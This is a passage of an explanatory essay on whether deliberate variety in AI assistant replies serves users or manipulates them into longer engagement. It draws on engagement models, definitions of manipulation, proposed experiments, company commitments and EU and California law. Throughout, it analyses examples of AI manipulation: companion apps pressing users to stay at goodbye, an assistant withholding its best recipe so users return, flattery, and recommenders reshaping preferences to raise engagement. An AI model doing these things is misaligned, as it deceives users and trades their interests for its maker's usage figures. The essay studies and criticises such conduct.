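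The results are compatible with the experiments in which adverts made a sitcom more enjoyable. The sitcom's viewers did not choose the interruptions, which gave them a rest when they were tired, and they went back to the same programme afterwards. People who skip from one video to the next may never settle into any of them, because switching gives them a reason to keep looking.

An assistant can make switching very easy, as it did for the person who kept turning down suggestions and ended up ordering a pizza. Each suggestion is quick to reject, and another follows. A user might enjoy dinner more if the assistant said more about the first dish, such as how it tastes and how long it takes. A designer could test this by giving some people one well-described dish and others ten to flip through, then asking both groups the next day how they liked their dinner. The link between switching and boredom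 has not yet been tested for assistants.

### A system that learns what keeps people there

This can happen without anyone intending it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a platform whose operators want to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, although the guest may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad.

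Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, such as a post or a video, the impulsive self may automatically go on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the person would gain by spending the same time on something else.
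- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the span.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. They call this moreishness.

The session has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user consumes 1 / (1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self may keep the user there for another p / (1 − p) items. These are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each costs W because the user could have been doing something else. Adding the phases together gives

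items consumed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

The reflective self can foresee how a typical session will go. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away altogether.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and the platform makes its items more moreish without making them better.

| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
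| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.75, use goes up from two items to five and the benefit falls by three quarters. A platform that measures only use would see steady improvement until p reached 0.8. Just above that point the user quits, and a designer who thought longer sessions meant happier users would not understand why.

The model has no term for novelty or its timing, so applying it to variety requires assuming that novel items are sometimes more moreish. Suppose people who are about to leave a conversation send one more message if the assistant mentions an unfamiliar dish. If training rewards longer conversations, the assistant will learn to mention unfamiliar dishes at that moment, even though nobody wrote a rule to do so. The Facebook video system described earlier shows that a system with no diversity goal can learn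 when variety increases use, but it does not show that the extra variety harmed viewers.

Novelty may also make items better. If v rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, a moderate amount of novelty benefits the user. The benefit peaks at 4.17, when p is about 0.29 and the user consumes 2.4 items. In this example, a platform that adds a little novelty increases both use and benefit. But if it keeps adding novelty until use peaks, at 7.7 items when p is about 0.85, the benefit falls to zero.

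Even someone with no impulsive self can consume more and benefit less. With p at 0, if v falls from 3 to 1.8 and q rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the user consumes four items instead of two, but the benefit drops from 4 to 3.2. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant could have the same fault if it suggested many variations on a soup before mentioning the one with ingredients the user already had.

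A conversation also differs from a feed because the user usually has to type something or make a choice before the next item appears. In an extended version of the model, having to choose interrupts the impulsive self, but previews of the options can draw it back in. If each option has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 49% with three options and 67% with five. More options also help the reflective self, which can pick the best one. In the paper's calculations, the number of options that maximised use tended to exceed the number that was best for the user, although the paper also constructs a case where the reverse is true.

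Kleinberg and colleagues' theoretical model describes how use and benefit could diverge, but they did not fit it to data from real users. It assumes that past use doesn't change what the user wants later, so it leaves out habits and any growing appetite for novelty. It also can't establish whether a particular assistant's maker trains on engagement. If the maker does, the model gives a reason to doubt that users benefit when they send more messages after the assistant becomes more varied.

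### When engagement calls for too little variety

Training on engagement can also produce too little variety. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a service that recommends two items at a time, each either popular or niche. Almost everyone finds the popular items fairly good. Most people dislike the niche items, but a few love them. Each time, the user picks one of the two items or neither, and the service counts only whether they picked something.

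If few enough people love the niche items, the service gets the most engagement by never recommending them, because engagement has a ceiling. Suppose popular items have an average value of 1, and niche items have an average value of 9 for one user in ten and −1 for everyone else. With two popular items on offer, any user picks one about 84% of the time. For a niche fan, replacing one of them with a niche item raises that figure to almost 100%, and the value the fan gets from each visit rises from about 1.9 to 9.0. The service can measure the increase in picks but not the much larger increase in value.

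Besbes and colleagues compare this popular-only strategy with one that first offers one item of each type, then stops showing niche items to users whose choices suggest they don't want them. For a service that gives weight to future visits, this mixed strategy raised the value to users by 51% to 54% and reduced engagement by 1.2% or less. For a service that counts only the current visit, it would raise value by 29.3% and reduce engagement by 10.6%.

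Although these figures come from a model with values chosen to represent rare but strong tastes, they show why a designer can't protect users simply by removing variety. If an assistant recommends risotto to everyone because it gets the fewest rejections, the few people who would love a Georgian bean stew may never find out. The assistant could offer the stew alongside the risotto a few times and stop if the user isn't interested. This variety, unlike novelty that appears whenever the user is about to leave, has a purpose the user would probably accept, and it can end once the assistant has learned what they like.

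### Telling enjoyment from compulsion

A reasonable objection to these worries is that people come back because variety is pleasant. Diners may eat more of a varied meal because it tastes better, and people who stay with an assistant for an hour may be enjoying it. We don't call a novel manipulative just because it is hard to put down. But we can't tell from session lengths whether the objection is right, because both enjoyment and compulsion make sessions longer.

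Sessions may also be long for reasons other than variety. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), messages expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This is a correlation, and people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to write or receive such messages. Even so, if a new version of an AI companion is both more varied and more affectionate, its designer can't assume that the variety caused the extra use.

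Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, among other methods, that a platform ask people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. In the example above with p at 0.75, the average benefit rises from 2 for a session of one item to 2.2 for three items, then declines, and sessions of nine items or more leave the user worse off. If p were low, the user would still be interested in most long sessions, and satisfaction would eventually rise with length. A few hundred honest survey answers could therefore help a designer interpret the lengths of millions of sessions.

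The platform could also ask users how much time they had wanted to spend. In the same example, the user wanted two items and consumed five. Minimising unwanted time would be a poor goal by itself, since it is zero for a person who never opens the app. Breaks also give some evidence of what users want, because a person who is enjoying a series of stories will probably continue after a pause, while one who is reading on impulse may leave.

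| What a designer could observe | More likely if people enjoy the variety | More likely if it keeps them longer than they want |
|---|---|---|
| Session length compared with the user's plan | Close to the plan, or longer and they are glad | Longer, and they wish they had stopped |
| What happens at a break | Most people continue | Many people leave at once |
| A setting that turns the variation off | Few people use it | Many use it and are as satisfied with less use |
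| Satisfaction the next day | Higher after long sessions | Lower after long sessions |
| Attempts to cut down | People succeed easily | People try repeatedly and fail |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. Someone may leave at a break because they had finished anyway, and few people will use a setting that is hard to find. People may also report regret because they think an hour with a chatbot is embarrassing, even if they enjoyed it.

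*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes a more direct test. It examines the manipulative messages that companion apps send when a user tries to say goodbye, and tests whether they keep people on the app and whether enjoyment, curiosity, guilt or anger explains any extra use. If a message makes people stay without increasing their enjoyment, enjoyment can't be the reason they stayed. Researchers could test variety the same way, by having an assistant offer something new after some goodbyes and simply say goodbye after others.

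Enjoyment in the moment does not show that variety served the user. A person can enjoy each of six stories and still be angry at two in the morning that they stayed up so late. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's wishes as the person's real preferences, but the reflective self can be wrong too. Someone who planned to spend ten minutes on a story and stayed for forty may decide the next day that the plan was too strict. It is therefore worth asking people before and during the session, and again some time later.

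Research on long-term use gives another reason not to assume that returning users are satisfied. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice and found that those who interacted most intensively with chatbots at first tended to do so at the follow-up as well. The standardised coefficient was 0.43, so someone one standard deviation above average at the start would be expected to be 0.43 standard deviations above average later. Sustained companionship also predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The study doesn't prove that chatbots caused the decline, since people whose lives were already getting worse may have turned to them more, and it did not examine variety. Still, a designer who saw only these people's usage logs could easily have counted them among the product's most satisfied users.

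## Telling useful variety from manipulation

Session lengths can't show whether variety helped the people who stayed, so a designer needs another way to tell a helpful change from a manipulative one. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses a person's judgement. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how to define it precisely, and an ordinary dinner suggestion can count as manipulation under one definition but not another.

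### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions of manipulation and finds that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Its main concern is systems that learn to manipulate people without anyone planning it. It does not combine the four into one definition because it finds problems with each.

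A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect, and from those things to the reward. If a path to the reward runs through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. For example, an assistant whose reward depends on whether the user returns tomorrow would have an incentive to make them curious about tomorrow's recipe. It would not have that incentive if its reward depended only on how the user rated tonight's dinner.

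An incentive to manipulate doesn't show that manipulation has occurred, since the system may never have learned to act on it. A language model can also manipulate without any such incentive, by imitating manipulative characters in the novels it was trained on.

Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This definition separates a reliable pattern from an accident without claiming that the system has a mind. Kenton and colleagues define an agent roughly as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects, which gives one way to check for intent. Suppose an assistant keeps its best recipe for the next day. A tester could retrain it with simulated users who come back equally often whatever it suggests. If it then offers the best recipe at once, it was probably holding back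 to make people return.

Covertness is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. When the person knows about an influence, they call it persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not. But people can know about only part of an influence. A user may know that an assistant varies its suggestions without knowing that it saves the most unusual ones for when they are about to leave.

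Harm is difficult to establish because it requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. Someone has to decide what "better off" means, and people will disagree about this when, for example, the action affects political beliefs. In addition, some influence that looks manipulative leaves people better off.

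### Does the influence have to be hidden?

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation more narrowly, as intentional, hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how a person makes decisions. Manipulation in this sense need not cause harm. An assistant that secretly played on someone's fear of missing out to make them eat more vegetables would be manipulating them, even if their health improved.

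This explains why people can resent manipulation that turned out well, since they had no chance to refuse it. The intent requirement is harder to apply to learned behaviour. If a model learns to hold back recipes and nobody at the company knows, it is unclear who intended that. Carroll and colleagues mention the philosopher Marcia Baron's looser view that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A company that trains a model to bring people back, and never checks how it does so, would fit that description.

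In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) hold that manipulation need not be hidden, since people can be manipulated even when they know about the influence and how it works.

An experiment with 150 people gives this view some support. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that followed scripts containing manipulative patterns, such as flattery and favouring a brand. Participants could flag any turn that seemed manipulative, but 80% of them flagged none of the scripted manipulative turns. They flagged flattery only 4% of the time and followed the recommendations that came with it 77% of the time. They flagged the AI more often, 14% of the time, when it implied that it had human feelings or experiences,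 but still followed 73.3% of the recommendations.

Some participants also saw a warning whenever a separate program detected a manipulative pattern. They followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the group without warnings, but they did not flag more turns or report greater awareness. Noticing manipulation and resisting it seem to be partly separate. The human coders who checked the conversations did not always find the intended pattern, so some unflagged turns may have been harmless. None of the patterns was deliberate variation. Still, the results suggest that a company can't show that its assistant is free of hidden influence just by asking users whether they noticed any.

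### Why a change in preference or use is not enough

Carroll and colleagues object to defining manipulation as any significant change in a user's preferences, as one paper on recommenders did, because preferences change anyway and many changes are good. A program that puts maths exercises in a helpful order is supposed to change what students believe about maths. Someone who tries a Georgian bean stew and loves it has also changed their preferences, and has probably gained from it.

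The definition also misses some manipulation. An assistant could present a sponsor's sauce as the best one available and make a sale without changing what the person likes to eat.

A rise in use is no better as a test of manipulation. A person may use an assistant more because they are learning to cook, and in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues a little novelty can raise both use and benefit. Manipulation can also reduce use, because a user who trusts the sponsored suggestion stops asking. A feature can raise use and do harm without manipulating anyone. The varied exercise coach may have done both, but nobody had designed its scripts to get around people's judgement.

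### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate the changes a recommender causes from those that would have happened without it. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u(t), and the item the user picks as another list, x(t). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the item's value to the user, written u(t)·x(t). They then choose a set of "safe" preferences, s(t), and measure how far the user has moved from them:

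D = Σ E[u(t)·x(t) − s(t)·x(t)].

E is the average over chance, and the sum runs over all the user's choices. D is large when the user values what they picked much more than they would have under the safe preferences.

The safe preferences can be the ones the user started with, or the ones the user would have developed if the system had shown items at random ("natural preference shifts" in the paper). Suppose someone would have rated bean stew 4 out of 10 at the start, and rates it 9 after a month of suggestions. If the safe preferences are the starting ones, each stew dinner adds 5 to D. If they are the ones random suggestions would have produced, with stew at 8, each dinner adds only 1.

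The researchers tested this on simulated users. They trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement. They also trained a third for long-term engagement, but rewarded it for items that users would have valued with either set of safe preferences.

| What the recommender maximised | Value by users' current preferences | Value by their starting preferences | Value by preferences after random items |
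|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement plus safe preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender looks best when judged only by what users wanted at the end, but its items had slightly negative value by users' initial preferences. It had moved people towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. The third recommender largely avoided this, with some loss of engagement. The simulation can't show how often real recommenders do the same, because the researchers designed it so that a recommender would benefit from changing people's preferences.

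Random items are an awkward baseline for judging variety because a random recommender is itself highly varied. By this measure, an assistant that suggested a new dish every night could look natural, and one that let a contented person eat risotto all month might look suspicious.

### What people want their preferences to be

Ashton and Franklin object that these comparisons all leave out whether the user welcomes the change. People have preferences about their own preferences, which philosophers call meta-preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because mushroom dishes seem worth having. If an assistant helped by suggesting mild mushroom recipes and then gradually stronger ones, D could be large, yet the person would be grateful. Someone with a guilty pleasure, by contrast, enjoys something but wishes they didn't.

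People also care how their preferences change. The author who wants to like mushrooms might object to an assistant that hid them in sauces. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users its estimate of what they like and let them correct it. A dinner assistant might ask, "You seem to want something new every night. Is that right?" Dev, who kept rejecting risotto only because the assistant pushed it, could then say no.

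Meta-preferences are a better guide than the measures so far, because they let a person welcome one change and refuse another. But Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could get around this by changing the meta-preferences. After a year of being offered something new every night, a user might sincerely say that they want to be an adventurous eater. It would be hard to know whether the assistant had helped them discover this desire or had instilled it. Asking them before the year began would at least provide a baseline.

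### Four cases

The accounts agree about some kinds of variation and disagree about others.

| Case | Is it hidden influence? | Would users welcome it? | Would a comparison with random suggestions catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a greeting | Usually not | Most would not mind | No, and there is little to catch |
| Rotating dinner ideas on request | No | Yes | No, and there is little to catch |
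| Alternating medical advice for freshness | Hidden, but perhaps not intended to influence a decision | No | Probably not |
| Holding back a good suggestion | Yes, if the user doesn't know | No | Probably not |

Suppose an assistant says "Good evening" on Monday and "What are we cooking?" on Tuesday. Its maker may hope the change brings people back, but these greetings don't exploit a weakness or harm the user. The case changes if the assistant tries many greetings on each person and keeps whichever one makes them return. With a lonely user, it might settle on "I missed you." The assistant has then used variation to find a weakness, and the user doesn't know how it chose that line.

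When someone asks for a different dinner every night, the assistant can vary its suggestions without manipulating the user, who knows about the variation and wanted it. The user's tastes may change, which would make this manipulation under a test that counts any change in preference, and that is a good reason to reject the test. If the assistant secretly favours dishes that use a sponsor's sauce, the request for variety doesn't excuse that, because the user never agreed to it.

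Suppose someone with a sprained ankle asks an assistant for advice on Monday and again on Wednesday. The assistant recommends rest the first time and exercise the second, only because repeating itself would sound stale. This could delay the person's recovery, and they would reasonably think the change had a medical reason. But the designer wanted fresh replies and was not trying to steer anyone's decision, so the definition by Susser and colleagues may not cover this case. Baron's looser view might, if the designer was reckless. I would call this mainly bad advice, and manipulation only secondarily, if at all. Variation can be wrong without being manipulative. If rest and exercise were equally good, the assistant could present both on Monday and let the user choose.

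The last case is an assistant that has found the ideal recipe but offers a worse one tonight so that the user will try again tomorrow. The user gets a worse dinner without knowing why, and only the company benefits. If the assistant does this reliably because it brings people back, it meets all four criteria that Carroll and colleagues discuss. Nobody's taste in food has to change, so a measure based on preferences could miss it.

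The accounts disagree when the assistant admits what it is doing: "I have a better recipe, but you'll have to come back tomorrow for it." Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, because nothing is hidden. Carroll and colleagues would class it as coercion if the user is unwilling and knows about the influence. That seems too strong for a recipe, especially since their paper also describes coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and the user can look for a recipe elsewhere. Ashton and Franklin could still call it manipulation, which seems closest to how most people would react. The delay would not be objectionable if the user had asked for one surprise recipe a day.

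An assistant may also hold back risotto because the person had it yesterday and will enjoy it more next week. A log would look the same as in the manipulative case, because in both the assistant could have suggested a favourite and didn't. Unlike a manipulative assistant, one acting for the user's sake could explain its reason without spoiling the effect. It can also hand over the recipe at once if the user says, "Just give me the best one now."

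### A test a company could run

A company could find out in a few months whether varying its assistant's outputs helps people. Suppose it makes a dinner assistant and is considering adding unfamiliar dishes to the suggestions.

First, the company would ask each participant what they want from the assistant, before they see the feature. One person may want to cook at home four nights a week, and another to decide on dinner within ten minutes. The company should also ask how much time participants want to spend with the assistant over the next month, a question Carroll and colleagues suggest for social media.

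The study would then randomly assign people to the varied or unvaried version for, say, eight weeks. It should test new wording and new dishes separately, unlike the exercise coach experiment, which changed several things at once.

The company should measure use separately from whether people meet their own goals. Its logs record messages and visits, but not whether anyone cooked, so it could ask about that in a short weekly question. It should keep asking people who stop using the assistant, since otherwise the results would leave out those who disliked it most. Several weeks after the eight-week period ends, it would ask everyone again whether they had met their goal, whether they were glad of the time they spent, and which version they would choose.

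The number of participants depends on how small an effect the company wants to detect. If d is the difference between the groups' average goal scores, divided by how much individual scores typically vary, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A small difference of d = 0.1 requires 1,568 people per group. This would be expensive for a university but easy for a company with millions of users.

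The varied version should have an off switch, and the company should record who uses it. Comparing people who turn the feature off with people who leave it on would be misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways. The company can get around this by choosing at random who sees a clear reminder of the switch. In a made-up example, 30% of those with a reminder turn the feature off, compared with 5% of the rest. The reminded group cooks 3.1 dinners a week on average and the others cook 3.0. The reminder led an extra 25% of people to switch, and dinners rose by 0.1, so the estimated effect for each of those people is

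0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 more dinners a week.

This calculation assumes that the reminder affects cooking only by getting people to use the switch. If the reminder also makes them think about their goals, the estimate will be too high.

The company should decide in advance which results would make it drop the feature, because it will be tempted to find a reason to keep a feature that raised use.

| Use | The person's own goal | What people say weeks later | What the company should do |
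|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Met more often | They would choose the feature again | Keep it |
| Rises | Met less often | They are no gladder of the time spent | Drop it |
| Rises | No change | They wish they had spent less time | Drop it |
| Rises | Met less often | They have a new goal and are glad of it | Offer it only to people who ask |
| Falls | Met as often or more | They would choose the feature again | Keep it, because it saves them time |

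The clearest evidence against the feature would be that use rises while people succeed less at their own goals, and that people who turn it off because of the reminder do better. Even this would not prove manipulation, since the feature might harm people by accident. But if the company saw those results and kept the feature on because use had risen, it could no longer call the harm an accident.

The fourth row is the hardest to judge. Someone who wanted quick dinners and now loves spending an hour on new recipes may have discovered a hobby, or the assistant may have changed what they want in a way that suits its maker. If a similar number of people in the unvaried group took up cooking as a hobby, the feature probably wasn't the cause.

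### What companies have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it includes a commitment to optimise replies for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Withholding a recipe so that someone returns tomorrow would seem to break that commitment.

OpenAI's promise sensibly includes the word "non-beneficial", because an hour with a good tutor is worth having. But the word also means that nobody can tell from usage figures whether the company has kept its promise. To check, OpenAI would need something like the test above, with a measure of benefit that doesn't come from its logs. It also has a reason to want more use, because it decided in January 2026 to introduce advertising in ChatGPT.

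OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new version of the Spec or teach a model something that conflicts with it. The Spec also covers only the model, not the whole product, so a model could follow it fully while another part of the app sent a notification at nine every evening.

Anthropic's published prompt for Claude covers a narrower situation, in which a user indicates that they are ready to end a conversation. Anthropic instructs Claude to respect that, and not to ask them to stay or try to get another message out of them. The companion apps described earlier did the opposite when users said goodbye. The instruction would rule out asking "Before you go, have you ever tried tamarind?" but not holding back the tamarind recipe before the user had mentioned leaving.

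### What outsiders can check

A researcher outside Anthropic could easily test its instruction by holding 300 ordinary conversations, saying goodbye in each, and counting how often the assistant tries to keep the conversation going. If it never did, the true rate would probably be below 1%, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 3/n when there are no cases in n trials. The result would apply only to the kinds of conversation in the test.

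OpenAI has released tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Model Spec, and outsiders can start with those. But the commitment on time spent concerns what the company intends in training, which outsiders can't verify from the models' replies. They would need to know what the training rewarded and what the company did when an experiment raised use without helping anyone.

A published prompt may not be complete, either. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, asked Claude about a set of rules that was missing from Anthropic's published text. Claude replied that extra blocks, including notes on memory, follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on. A model's description of its own instructions can be wrong, but Willison concluded that Anthropic had left important parts of the prompt unpublished. Those parts could include an instruction to vary suggestions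 for returning users.

To test whether the assistant holds back suggestions, outsiders could change what it has to gain. They could ask for a recipe from two sets of new accounts, with one set adding, "I'm deleting this app tonight." If independent cooks consistently preferred the recipes given to people who were leaving, that would suggest the assistant holds back its best ideas from people who might return. It would not be proof, because the extra sentence might affect the replies in another way, such as by making the assistant try to impress. To check, they could have a third set of accounts say, "This is my last dinner in this flat," which also marks an ending but doesn't involve leaving the app.

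Companies hold the most useful evidence. Carroll and colleagues point out that outside researchers need a company's permission to study a live recommender properly, and that companies rarely give it when the results could damage their reputation. A company could publish the results of its variation experiments, including how many people used the off switch, without revealing how its model works.

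### The law in December 2026

No law discussed here prohibits an assistant from varying its replies. Some laws and proposals restrict manipulation or features that encourage excessive use, and these could apply to certain kinds of variation.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most direct prohibition. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that harmfully distort behaviour by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. These bans have applied since February 2025. Holding back a recipe probably doesn't cause enough harm to be banned. Alternating medical advice could, but a regulator would still have to show that the assistant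 used a manipulative or deceptive technique.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. An early draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use it more. Legislators removed this clause before passing the bill. The final law focuses on other protections, including rules for conversations about suicide and, for users the company knows to be minors, a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. The deleted clause is the closest any of these texts came to regulating variety itself. It would have been hard to apply, because almost any assistant's replies vary unpredictably in quality, and there is little evidence so far that this keeps people using chatbots.

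The European Commission went further on 11 November 2026, when it proposed the Digital Fairness Act. The act is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban businesses from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's Digital Services Act already contains a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and has exceptions. The new ban would cover any business that deals with consumers through an online interface. The Commission could fine businesses up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

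The proposal also treats a consumer's decision to continue using a service as a "transactional decision", according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Under this definition, a company whose assistant manipulates someone into continuing to chat could break consumer law even if it sells them nothing during the chat. Courts might have to decide whether a recipe the assistant holds back counts as part of an "interface".

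Article 17 covers addictive features, including autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). In most cases, companies would have to let people turn these features off. The Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that this leaves people to protect themselves, and fears a repeat of cookie banners. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off until people turned them on.

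If deliberate variation is on by default, people may leave it on because they overlook the off switch, so evidence from people who had to turn it on would be easier to interpret.

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category. It argues that there is no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that defining them by "compulsive" or "excessive" use would raise the question of whether engaging books and television are also addictive. The objection to the definition is fair, because "excessive" means little without a standard. That standard could be the person's own goal, so someone who stays up until two in the morning to finish a novel and is glad they did hasn't read excessively. The argument about clinical evidence is less persuasive, since a feature can keep people using it longer than they want without causing a clinical disorder.

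*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) traces manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement. If this is right, an off switch doesn't remove the cause, because the company still earns more when people leave the feature on.

The Commission has also proposed a KIDS Act to protect children online. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which would create legal duties. Lawmakers will have to decide what the term covers. If "certain AI interactions" included any reply that differs from the last one, the rule would cover an assistant that varies its dinner suggestions because the user asked it to. A narrower rule could cover only novelty that a company adds to keep people using its product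 longer than they planned.
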